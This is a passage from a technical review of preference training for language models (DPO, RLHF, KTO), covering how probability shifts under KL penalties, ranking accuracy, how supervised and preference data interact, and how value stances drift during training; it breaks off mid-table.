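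Sampling makes the soft limit much stricter. The formula describes where training would end if it covered every response, but the objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from averages the reward over responses the model generates. With one sample for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, a kind of response with a probability of 1% would appear about 310 times, while one with a probability of one in a million would have about a 3% chance of appearing. If it never appears, its advantage has no effect on training, whether that advantage is 1.38 or 100.

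The model may still learn, in stages, to write a response that it rarely produces at first. A network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so rewarding a fairly good one can make a similar but better one more likely, and later samples may include it. This works only if the model already writes some intermediate responses occasionally and the reward model scores them well.

### What DPO does with a finite set of pairs

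DPO doesn't depend on sampling in this way. Its difficulties come from what its preference pairs leave out. Rearranging the formula for the best model gives the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves the DPO loss. With enough comparisons to link all possible responses, minimising this loss would recover $\pi^*$. A real dataset often has just two responses per prompt, and the loss then depends only on their probabilities relative to each other.

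For example, suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers these to 5% and 0.1%. The chosen response's probability has halved, but the rejected one's has fallen a hundredfold, so at β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52. Almost 15% of the total probability has moved to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

The chosen response should sometimes become less likely. In the formula, a response gains probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, a kind of average over everything the reference model might write. When both responses in a pair are poor, as in much of the harmless part of HH, the best model makes both less likely and moves their probability to better responses. But the pair contains no information about what those better responses are.

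*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that, on test data too, the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fall after DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the lost probability moves to responses outside the preference data, as it must when both responses in a pair become less likely.

DPO can even break the hard limit, producing a model that gives responses the reference model never would. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample with three possible responses. The first is a little better than the second, the third is terrible, and the reference model never produces the third. All the preference data come from the reference model, so they compare only the first two. Suppose training moves the first response from 60% to 0.9% and the second from 40% to 0.1%, leaving the terrible response at 99%. The DPO loss improves, because the first response is now nine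 times as likely as the second, up from 1.5 times. The true KL penalty for this model would be infinite.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the drop in the probability of the dataset's responses under DPO to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises changes only to responses in the dataset. In the KL penalty, each response contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot t\log t$, where $t$ is its new probability divided by its old one. This contribution is negative when $t$ is below 1, and lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37. Normally, making some responses rarer makes others more common, and the positive contributions from those others more than offset the negative ones. If the penalty leaves out responses outside the dataset, making the dataset's responses rarer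 can lower the total penalty. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best solution to this reduced objective cuts every response in the dataset to about 37% of its original probability or less.

A DPO run does not have to end there, since the full objective leads to the same loss. Pipano and colleagues propose a replacement penalty with its minimum at $t=1$. It reduced the fall in their experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard tests.

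#### Where the probability goes

According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability that responses in the preference pairs lose during DPO can shift to responses that were already likely before it began, even if nobody prefers them. The supervised model's tendencies can then grow stronger even if none of the pairs contain them.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that the probability a preferred response loses during DPO can also shift to responses with the opposite meaning. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with one token to say whether it agrees. They gave each model one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

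| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" with a space before it |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah" and other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and other forms of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |

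The last case is harmless because the model still agrees. In the three harmful cases, the two answers in the pair mean nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model chooses tokens. Each token has a vector, and the closer the model's internal state is to that vector, the more likely the token becomes. DPO moves the state along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens. The vectors for "No" and "Never" share a component for disagreement, which cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

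The same thing can happen with whole responses. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The supervised stage doesn't seem to be the cause, since the one-token experiments gave similar results with base models without SFT.

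The formula also assumes that training can set every probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests a toy model with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0 points and a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. With ten comparisons for each pair of responses, DPO gives the best response 48% of the probability, and the average reward is 1.17. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other two pairs, the best response gets only 21%, and the average reward falls to 0.895, below the 1 that an even split would give. Real models are far more flexible, but their responses also share parameters, and datasets such as SHP have many more pairs for some prompts than for others.

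### Reversing the reference model's ranking

The reference model often gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so preference training has to reverse that order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models give the chosen response the higher probability. Most of the preference-trained models they tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets, including HH and SHP.

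The KL penalty explains little of this. If a fraction α of people prefer the chosen response, the best model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate how accurate several public models would have been after perfect training. For Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B, both trained with DPO, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β was 99%, but both models scored 42%. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and people often prefer them, which partly explains the low score. After adjusting for length, the models scored 54% and 53%, against ideal medians of 98% and 97%.

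DPO can reduce its loss a lot without reversing any of the reference model's wrong rankings. Let $c$ be the log of how many times more likely the rejected response is than the chosen one under the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.64 for a pair with $c=1$, to 0.31 for $c=10$, and to 0.007 for $c=50$. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so $c$ can easily be large. A difference of 0.25 per token gives $c=50$ over 200 tokens.

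To see what happens in practice, the researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap in pairs that were already ranked correctly. More pairs changed order later, but by then the model was overfitting. HH was the only training dataset, though the theorem doesn't depend on it.

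Chen and colleagues don't treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. A model can rank a pair of responses correctly and still write something worse than either. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the quality of its answers fell.

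#### Later replies

DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking, and researchers have responded to this result in two opposite ways. *FocalPO* (2025) gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, try to correct more of the wrong ones.

They argue that the problem is that DPO reduces the weight on a pair too soon. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response is 3 below that of the rejected one under the reference model, and training narrows the difference to 1. The ranking is still wrong, but with β = 1 the weight on this pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. With β = 0.1 it would be 0.45, so at common settings the problem is serious only when the differences are at least ten times larger, as they can be for long responses.

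A better reference model helps only a little. Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama-3 8B model already trained on preferences ranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback wrongly. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral wherever that model prefers the rejected response, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. With the same supervised model, data and settings, the model trained with DPO ranked 55.9% of evaluation pairs correctly, and the one trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% correctly. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred HyPO's answers 56% of the time. HyPO relies on the labels being right. If the reference model disagrees with a pair because someone mislabelled it, HyPO trains the model more strongly towards the worse response.

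Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that even the best model keeps a wrong ranking when $c$ is at least as large as the reward advantage divided by β. Their conclusion that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives seems too strong. DPO's derivation requires the chosen response to have a higher reward, not a higher final probability, and both methods have the same optimum if the data contain the true proportions of people who prefer each response. The methods can differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO then treats one person's choice as certain and keeps widening the gap between the two responses as long as training continues, while a reward model fitted to many pairs normally assigns them a moderate difference in reward.

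Yang and colleagues add a constraint that favours the chosen response outright. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 28.9 with DPO to 32.6, and the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1 to 26.6. These gains are useful, but they don't suggest that wrong rankings were the main limit on the model's quality.

### When optimal DPO favours the minority

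Perfect training can also leave the less popular response ahead. Theorem 4.3 in the KTO paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues considers a prompt with two possible responses, where a fraction $p$ of comparisons, more than half, favour $a$ and the rest favour $b$. DPO's loss is lowest when β times the difference between the two log-ratios, $g_a-g_b$, equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The optimal model therefore still gives $b$ the higher probability if

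$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)<(1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives $a$ a probability of 1% and $b$ 99%. Training on these preferences multiplies the odds of $a$ by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. This raises them from 1:99 to about 0.58:1, so the optimal model writes $a$ only 37% of the time. DPO has learned the majority preference, since the reward implied by its probabilities is higher for $a$, but the reference model's odds in favour of $b$ outweigh that difference.

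The result is sensitive to all three numbers. If $a$ had started at 2%, it would have finished at 54%. If 70% of people had preferred it, it would have gone from 1% to 98%. With β at 0.5 and a 60% majority, $a$ would finish below 50% if it started below 31%. The noisy labels in HH suggest that narrow majorities are common in this kind of data, so this case is plausible.

The theorem also states that KTO's update makes $a$ more likely relative to $b$, provided that desirable and undesirable responses have equal weight. The contrast with DPO is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem describes where DPO's training ends but only the direction of each KTO step. DPO's first steps also favour $a$, but DPO reaches a point where it stops. KTO keeps moving towards the majority's choice, though training may end before $a$ overtakes $b$. If training runs for long enough, the minority's choice may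 all but disappear, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this would conflict with many theories of fairness.

The same thing would happen in RLHF with a reward model that matched these preferences, because RLHF would then have the same optimum as DPO. Developers can avoid this by lowering β or by starting from a supervised model that already produces $a$ more often.

### Why none of this sets a fixed cap on quality

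The formula limits how far the best model can move from the reference model. If the highest and lowest rewards for a prompt differ by $R$, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$. The KL divergence can't exceed $R/\beta$ either, because the reference model has no KL penalty and the best model must gain at least enough reward over it to offset its own. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are a factor of about 22,000 and a KL divergence of 10.

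These limits restrict how far the model's probabilities can change, but a small change in probabilities can make a large difference to quality. In the worked example, raising the better response's probability from 1% to 60% required a KL divergence of only 2.1. If that response is the correct answer to a question, the model has gone from almost always wrong to more often right than wrong. A complete change of tone could require a larger KL divergence without improving the answers.

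The examples used to fine-tune the reference model don't cap the quality of the model trained from it. Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO on a Pythia 2.8B model that had been fine-tuned on the chosen replies in the HH dataset. GPT-4 rated the final model's answers above those replies, but it did not do so for the fine-tuned model without DPO.

The limits also depend on things developers can change. Halving β has the same effect on the best model as doubling every reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β between 0.1 and 0.5 for KTO when the reference model is already very good, and below 0.1 when it has had SFT on the same data. Developers can also replace the reference model between rounds of training, so that departure is measured from a new starting point each time. They can't work out from the formula alone how much a given β will affect a model's values, because that depends on what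 the reward favours, so they have to run experiments.

Weakening the reference model's influence can make a model's answers worse. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 2.8B with that influence scaled from zero to twice its normal strength. The versions that moved furthest from the reference model ranked more pairs of answers correctly, but GPT-4 preferred their own answers less often. Chen and colleagues suspect that these models lost some of the writing ability they gained in pretraining.

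## Whether a better supervised mixture stays better after preference training

Developers usually judge a supervised mixture by testing the supervised model. Those tests are a useful guide only if the better supervised model also makes the better assistant after preference training. Finding out takes an experiment, because the formula for the best model under a KL penalty describes probabilities rather than quality.

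### What a fair comparison requires

In the basic design, researchers fine-tune copies of one base model on different mixtures, give every copy the same preference training, and test each copy before and after. For any two models A and B,

$$\text{lead of A after}=\text{lead of A before}+(\text{gain of A}-\text{gain of B})$$

In the earlier example, the heavily supervised model's lead over the lightly supervised one shrank from 10 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 3 after preference training. If the two models had come from different mixtures, a developer might reasonably have decided that the better mixture wasn't worth the effort. The lead stays about the same size only if both models gain about the same amount from preference training.

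The preference data can also favour one of the mixtures. DPO works best on responses like those the model already writes, so pairs sampled from A would probably help A more than B. Sampling new pairs from each model avoids this, but then the models no longer train on the same data. It is safer to repeat the comparison with several preference sets and train each combination more than once, to show how much of a small difference is due to chance.

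### Three mixtures before and after DPO

Djuhera and colleagues ran the basic version of this experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on Tülu 3, SmolTalk and TuluTalk, then ran DPO on each resulting model with the preference data that the Allen Institute had made for Tülu 3. Their overall average covers 14 benchmarks, twelve from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of open models) and two that test coding.

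| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average after SFT | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| Overall average after DPO | 51.89 | 52.96 | 53.08 |
| Gain | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| Leaderboard 1 after SFT | 62.63 | 65.19 | 65.26 |
| Leaderboard 1 after DPO | 64.32 | 67.66 | 67.90 |
| Gain | 1.69 | 2.47 | 2.64 |
| Leaderboard 2 after SFT | 37.47 | 38.24 | 38.40 |
| Leaderboard 2 after DPO | 40.29 | 40.12 | 39.83 |
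| Gain | 2.82 | 1.88 | 1.43 |

The mixtures kept the same ranking on the overall average after DPO, and the larger gaps remained. TuluTalk's lead over Tülu 3 fell only from 1.30 points to 1.19, and SmolTalk's lead over Tülu 3 stayed at about 1.1. The choice of mixture mattered nearly as much as DPO did. The Tülu 3 model scored 51.89 after DPO, barely more than the TuluTalk model scored without it.

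TuluTalk and SmolTalk are effectively tied. TuluTalk's lead falls from 0.24 to 0.12, and a model could gain 0.12 on this average by solving three more of the 164 problems in HumanEval. SmolTalk was also slightly ahead in the trial with smaller samples.

#### Why the averages hide larger changes

Individual benchmarks moved much more than the overall average. The three mixtures ranked in the same order before and after DPO on nine of the 14 benchmarks, and the top mixture stayed the same on 11. On TruthfulQA, DPO helped the weakest model, Tülu 3, the most. It gained 9.9 points and the SmolTalk model gained 6.7, which narrowed the gap between them from 9.3 points to 6.2.

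On Leaderboard 2, the order of the models reversed completely after DPO because of one benchmark, MATH, a set of competition problems. The Tülu 3 model rose from 12.3% to 20.9% on it, while each of the others gained about 2 points. On the other five benchmarks, the SmolTalk model had the highest average and the Tülu 3 model the lowest, both before and after DPO.

The same Tülu 3 model got worse at school mathematics. Its GSM8K score dropped from 74.4% to 69.5%, or about 65 fewer correct answers, although the three models had been within half a point of each other after SFT. It would be odd for DPO to improve a model's competition mathematics while damaging its school mathematics, so a change in how the model lays out its answers, which the scoring software has to read, seems at least as likely an explanation. The nearly identical average gains of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk are partly a coincidence,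 since they come from different changes.

#### How hard a test this was

DPO training was fairly light, with one pass through the preference data at a tenth of the learning rate used for SFT. The penalty for leaving the reference model was not especially strict, even with a β of 5, because this version of DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. That β is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.025 for a 200-token response. Longer training might have moved the three models closer together.

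There was also only one preference set, and it was made for Tülu 3. It includes on-policy data and draws on WildChat, UltraFeedback and persona-based instructions, which are also sources for the Tülu 3 supervised mixture. The familiar style might have helped the Tülu 3 model, or the repetition might have left it with less to learn. The Tülu 3 model gained as much as the SmolTalk model on average, so neither effect was large, or the two cancelled out.

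Preference data mostly describe the quality of open-ended answers, but none of the 14 benchmarks uses a judge to compare such answers. The mixtures also had similar scores before DPO. Orca-AgentInstruct, another supervised mixture, averaged only 47.72 after SFT, almost four points below TuluTalk. Running DPO on that model would have shown whether preference training can make up for a clearly worse mixture, but the researchers didn't do it.

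### Archangel: one mixture, seven model sizes

The Archangel models were all fine-tuned on the same mixture, but they can show how much preference training adds after supervised fine-tuning, and therefore how much room a model that starts out weaker has to catch up.

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared DPO with conditional SFT, SLiC and a simplified PPO. SLiC adds an SFT term to a loss that separates chosen from rejected responses. The simplified PPO trained on the existing responses, with a reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the SFT targets.

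The gains over SFT were negligible up to 7 billion parameters. Only the 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models trained with DPO or the simplified PPO matched the target responses, winning at least half of their comparisons. The differences between methods were statistically significant only at these sizes. The simplified PPO did as well as DPO except at 30 billion parameters, even though its rewards indicated only which side of a pair a response came from.

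Contextual AI announced KTO as a big improvement on both standard fine-tuning and DPO. KTO had no significant advantage over DPO on the Pythia models, so any big improvement on DPO must have come from the Llama models.

#### Whether the overlap explains the small gains

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected larger gains with stronger base models or with less overlap between the supervised and preference data. Their later experiments with Mistral 7B, a stronger model than the first Llama at that size, support at least one of these expectations. In the comparison with ORPO, they used UltraChat for supervised training and UltraFeedback for preference training. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 6.4 to 7.8 with DPO and to 12.5 with KTO, and its GSM8K score rose from 39.0% to 40.0% with DPO and to 53.5% with KTO. A 7B model can therefore gain a lot from preference training, although DPO still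 added little.

They also trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant alone and asked people to compare its answers with the dataset's own replies. In 214 comparisons for each method, people preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Llama hadn't matched its targets on the combined data. This suggests that the base model matters, but the data changed too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. One could separate them by fine-tuning the same base model on two supervised sets, one taken from the chosen responses and one from elsewhere, and then giving both resulting models the same preference training.

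### The quality of the chosen responses

If preference training mostly teaches a model to imitate the chosen responses, the quality of those responses should determine how far the training can make up for a weak supervised mixture. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this on a single supervised model, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 mixture. They used 4,603 prompts from OpenAssistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, and removed any the model had seen in SFT. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied either the chosen or the rejected response in each preference pair while keeping the other fixed.

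The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | OpenAssistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |

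Improving the chosen response raised the UltraFeedback score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9. The pattern on OpenAssistant 2 is similar but weaker. Results on the other benchmarks are less consistent, though the best chosen responses usually gave the best results there too. A reward model sorted the responses and another language model judged the answers, so the effect could be exaggerated if both models rate the same kinds of response highly.

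#### Quality or contrast

Developers often look for pairs with a wide gap in quality because they expect models to learn more from a clear contrast. Better chosen responses also widen the gap, so Pan and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they kept the gap roughly constant and improved the chosen responses, the AlpacaEval score rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they widened the gap instead, it rose by 3.0 to 4.6.

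Even that overstates the value of contrast, because the chosen responses in the wide-gap sets were also somewhat better. In a comparison that changed only the rejected responses, widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points. A dataset like HH, with two replies per prompt and many poor chosen responses, would be hard to improve by keeping only the pairs with the clearest contrast.

#### When DPO turns into supervised fine-tuning

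In one setting, DPO is almost the same as SFT. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the model being trained writes every rejected response itself. DPO pushes each chosen response up and each rejected one down, and at the start it gives both pushes a weight of one half. When the model samples from its own distribution, the downward pushes average out to zero, because its probabilities always add up to 1 and can't all fall together. That leaves the upward push on the chosen responses, which is SFT. As training goes on, the weights drift away from one half, and this adds a small penalty for leaving the reference model. For small β, the gradient (the direction and size of each update) is approximately

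$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the SFT loss.

Pan and colleagues compared the online version of DPO with further SFT on the best responses. With UltraFeedback, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and SFT scored 35.8, while their scores on the other four benchmarks differed by less than a point. Ordinary DPO, which used the worst responses as the rejected ones, scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval. SFT therefore gave nearly all the improvement in conversation without any rejected responses. Ordinary DPO still did better than SFT at following instructions (77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval) and on TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1).

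*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports a similar result for filling gaps in computer code. Training on the chosen completions alone matched ORPO, which also used the rejected ones, while DPO collapsed on the same pairs. The task penalises writing past the end of the gap, but DPO can reward any completion that differs from the rejected one, even one that runs too long. The rejected completions were selected to be difficult, which may have made the chosen ones unusually informative.

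*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) provides evidence on the other side. It compares SFT and DPO on helpful and harmless preference data. DPO followed the intended preference more faithfully, and SFT on the harmless data didn't always make a model more harmless. That makes sense if the chosen responses are only the less harmful of two, as in much of HH, because SFT trains the model to imitate them without showing it the responses they were better than.

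### What happens when both stages share their sources

The link between DPO and SFT helps explain the small gains in Archangel. If a model has already learned to imitate the chosen responses, a preference stage that mainly teaches it to imitate them again is close to an extra pass through the supervised data. But the Archangel pairs were fixed in advance, so the approximation doesn't strictly apply to them, and another of Pan and colleagues' results suggests that shared data is more useful than this explanation implies.

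They derive the model that minimises the DPO loss directly from the two sides of the dataset, without assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. If the chosen responses to a prompt follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones an independent distribution $\pi_l$, the result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

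Suppose 60% of the chosen replies to a question and 40% of the rejected ones answer it directly, and the rest are evasive. SFT copies the proportions in its training data, so training on the chosen replies teaches the model to answer directly 60% of the time. DPO on the same data then multiplies the odds of a direct answer by $2.25^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1 the model would answer directly 77% of the time, and at β = 0.1 almost always. DPO therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

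Preference training can therefore still help when it shares data with the supervised stage, but the shared data limit what it can correct. If every reply in the pairs is poor, the data contain no better one to move towards. Pan and colleagues describe the quality of the chosen responses as a ceiling. That is right for the best reply available in the data but too strict for the average, because in the example the trained model gives the better kind of reply far more often than it appears in the chosen responses.

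This also suggests that a difference between models trained on two supervised mixtures should fade if the preference data contain good examples of what only one mixture covered, since the other model can then learn it. Otherwise, the difference has no particular reason to disappear. A developer who builds both stages from HH, SHP and OpenAssistant has few new examples in the second stage to correct weaknesses left by the first.

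#### Changing the preference data instead

Pan et al. and Djuhera et al. used nearly the same supervised model, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 mixture. Their scores for it before DPO agree to within half a point on TruthfulQA and IFEval. Comparing their results gives a rough idea of which stage's data mattered more.

| Supervised mixture | Preference data | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
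| Tülu 3 | None | 46.4 to 46.8 | 74.1 to 74.3 |
| Tülu 3 | OpenAssistant 2, best over worst | 48.4 | 72.3 |
| Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback, best over worst | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 preference data | 56.3 | 80.5 |
| SmolTalk | Tülu 3 preference data | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| TuluTalk | Tülu 3 preference data | 61.7 | 81.5 |

Changing the supervised mixture while keeping the preference data fixed moved the final TruthfulQA score by up to 6.2 points and IFEval by 2.3. Changing the preference data while keeping the supervised mixture fixed moved them by 13.8 and 8.2. The comparison is uneven because the two groups used different DPO settings and the OpenAssistant set had far fewer prompts. Still, a developer with a reasonable supervised mixture may gain more from better preference data than from further work on the mixture.

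Preference training can also weaken abilities the model gained from SFT. DPO on each of the seven OpenAssistant sets made the model worse at following instructions, lowering its IFEval score from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7.

### Experiments that cross only part of the design

Most studies hold one stage fixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) applies four preference methods to a single supervised LLaMA 7B, a good design for comparing methods but one that can't compare mixtures. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five preference datasets on Llama and Qwen models after SFT on the Tülu 3 mixture. The Tülu 3 preference data gave the best average for both models, but the study doesn't show whether it would do so after SFT on another mixture.

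In a closer example, from medicine, the model with more supervised training stayed ahead after preference training, but its lead narrowed. *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from two 3-billion-parameter models, T5 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 already instruction-tuned on hundreds of datasets. It trains both with SFT and then DPO on questions about clinical text. DPO raised their F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, by 1 to 3 points, and it helped plain T5 more. But Flan-T5 had scored 76.38 after SFT alone, over a point above the best T5 model with DPO.

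The ranking of preference methods can also depend on the supervised stage. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of DPO and ORPO changed with the amount of SFT. Testing the methods on only one supervised model could therefore lead to the wrong choice for another.

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams each built their own supervised and preference data. Nearly all of the first team's improvement came from SFT. On 50 of the team's own prompts, its supervised model beat the base model 64% of the time and lost 2% of the time, and the figures were the same after DPO. When the supervised and DPO models were compared directly on these prompts, they tied on 60%, and the DPO model won only 12% to 10%. The second team gained more from DPO. Its DPO model beat its supervised model 40% to 22% on 100 prompts from other teams. Because each team changed both datasets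 at once, we can't tell whether the second team had better preference data or a supervised model with more room to improve. Swapping the preference sets between teams would have answered that.

Few studies train every mixture on every preference set, partly because doing so takes a lot of compute. Three mixtures, three preference sets and three runs of each combination would require 27 rounds of preference training. Djuhera and colleagues report three, all on one 8-billion-parameter model. Their result makes it reasonable to choose between clearly different mixtures by testing the supervised models, at least when DPO comes next. The result is a less reliable guide for RLVR, where scores after SFT correlate only weakly with the final results.

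## Which stage sets a model's values and safety behaviour

Two assistants can have the same benchmark scores and very different opinions. One might argue for open borders while the other declines to take a side. Researchers test a model at several points during training to find out where such opinions come from.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on one of two supervised datasets, then applied preference training. They measured the opinions in each model's answers at checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

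### Measuring opinions as stances

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions. The researchers then grouped these by subject and kept 11 topics on which people's values differ, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. After filtering out questions that don't call for a value judgement, they drew 50 for each topic, or 550 in all. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

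The researchers sampled five answers to each question from every checkpoint. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and gave a probability for each of these stances. The averages over all the answers on a topic $T$ describe the model's position on it:

$$v_\theta(T)=\big(p_{\text{support}},\ p_{\text{neutral}},\ p_{\text{oppose}}\big)$$

The three numbers add up to 1, and "drift" is the change in one of them between two checkpoints. If a model's numbers on immigration go from (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) to (0.38, 0.58, 0.04), support has drifted by −0.12, neutrality by 0.38 and opposition by −0.26.

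The labels seem reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the 25,000 answers that both models labelled. But a stance is a narrow measure of values. Bhatia and colleagues point out that an answer opposing immigration for economic reasons gets the same label as one opposing it for cultural ones.

### Supervised fine-tuning moves stances early

Neither of the two supervised datasets is meant to teach opinions. One was the English part of WildChat, with about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with ChatGPT. The other was Alpaca, with about 47,000 examples of everyday tasks and responses from an older OpenAI model.

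Training on WildChat made the models much more neutral. On immigration, it raised Llama-3-3B's neutral share by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and increased support by 0.15. Over the 11 topics, neutrality rose by an average of 0.41 with WildChat and about 0.02 with Alpaca. WildChat increased neutrality on every topic in all four models, and nearly all of the change came by the first checkpoint, about 9% of the way through training.

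These shifts match the stances in the two datasets. The researchers searched both for conversations similar to their test questions and had the stances labelled in the same way. About 63% of the WildChat examples they found were neutral, while 62% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

When Llama-3-3B was asked whether abortion should be legal and free under any circumstances, the version trained on Alpaca answered yes. The version trained on WildChat replied that it had no personal opinions as an AI and set out both sides. That reply looks more like a habit ChatGPT had in 2023 than a considered position on abortion, so the study partly measures whether a model takes sides at all.

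### Preference training on standard data

The researchers then trained the supervised models on either UltraFeedback or HH, using 60,908 preference pairs in each case. They compared PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, with DPO and SimPO. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It compares the two responses' average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response's average to be higher by a set margin.

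The table puts the researchers' results for UltraFeedback next to the earlier effect of SFT on WildChat. The last three columns show further changes after SFT. The researchers don't name the model in their own table of these changes, but the accompanying discussion is about Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat.

| Topic and stance | SFT on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
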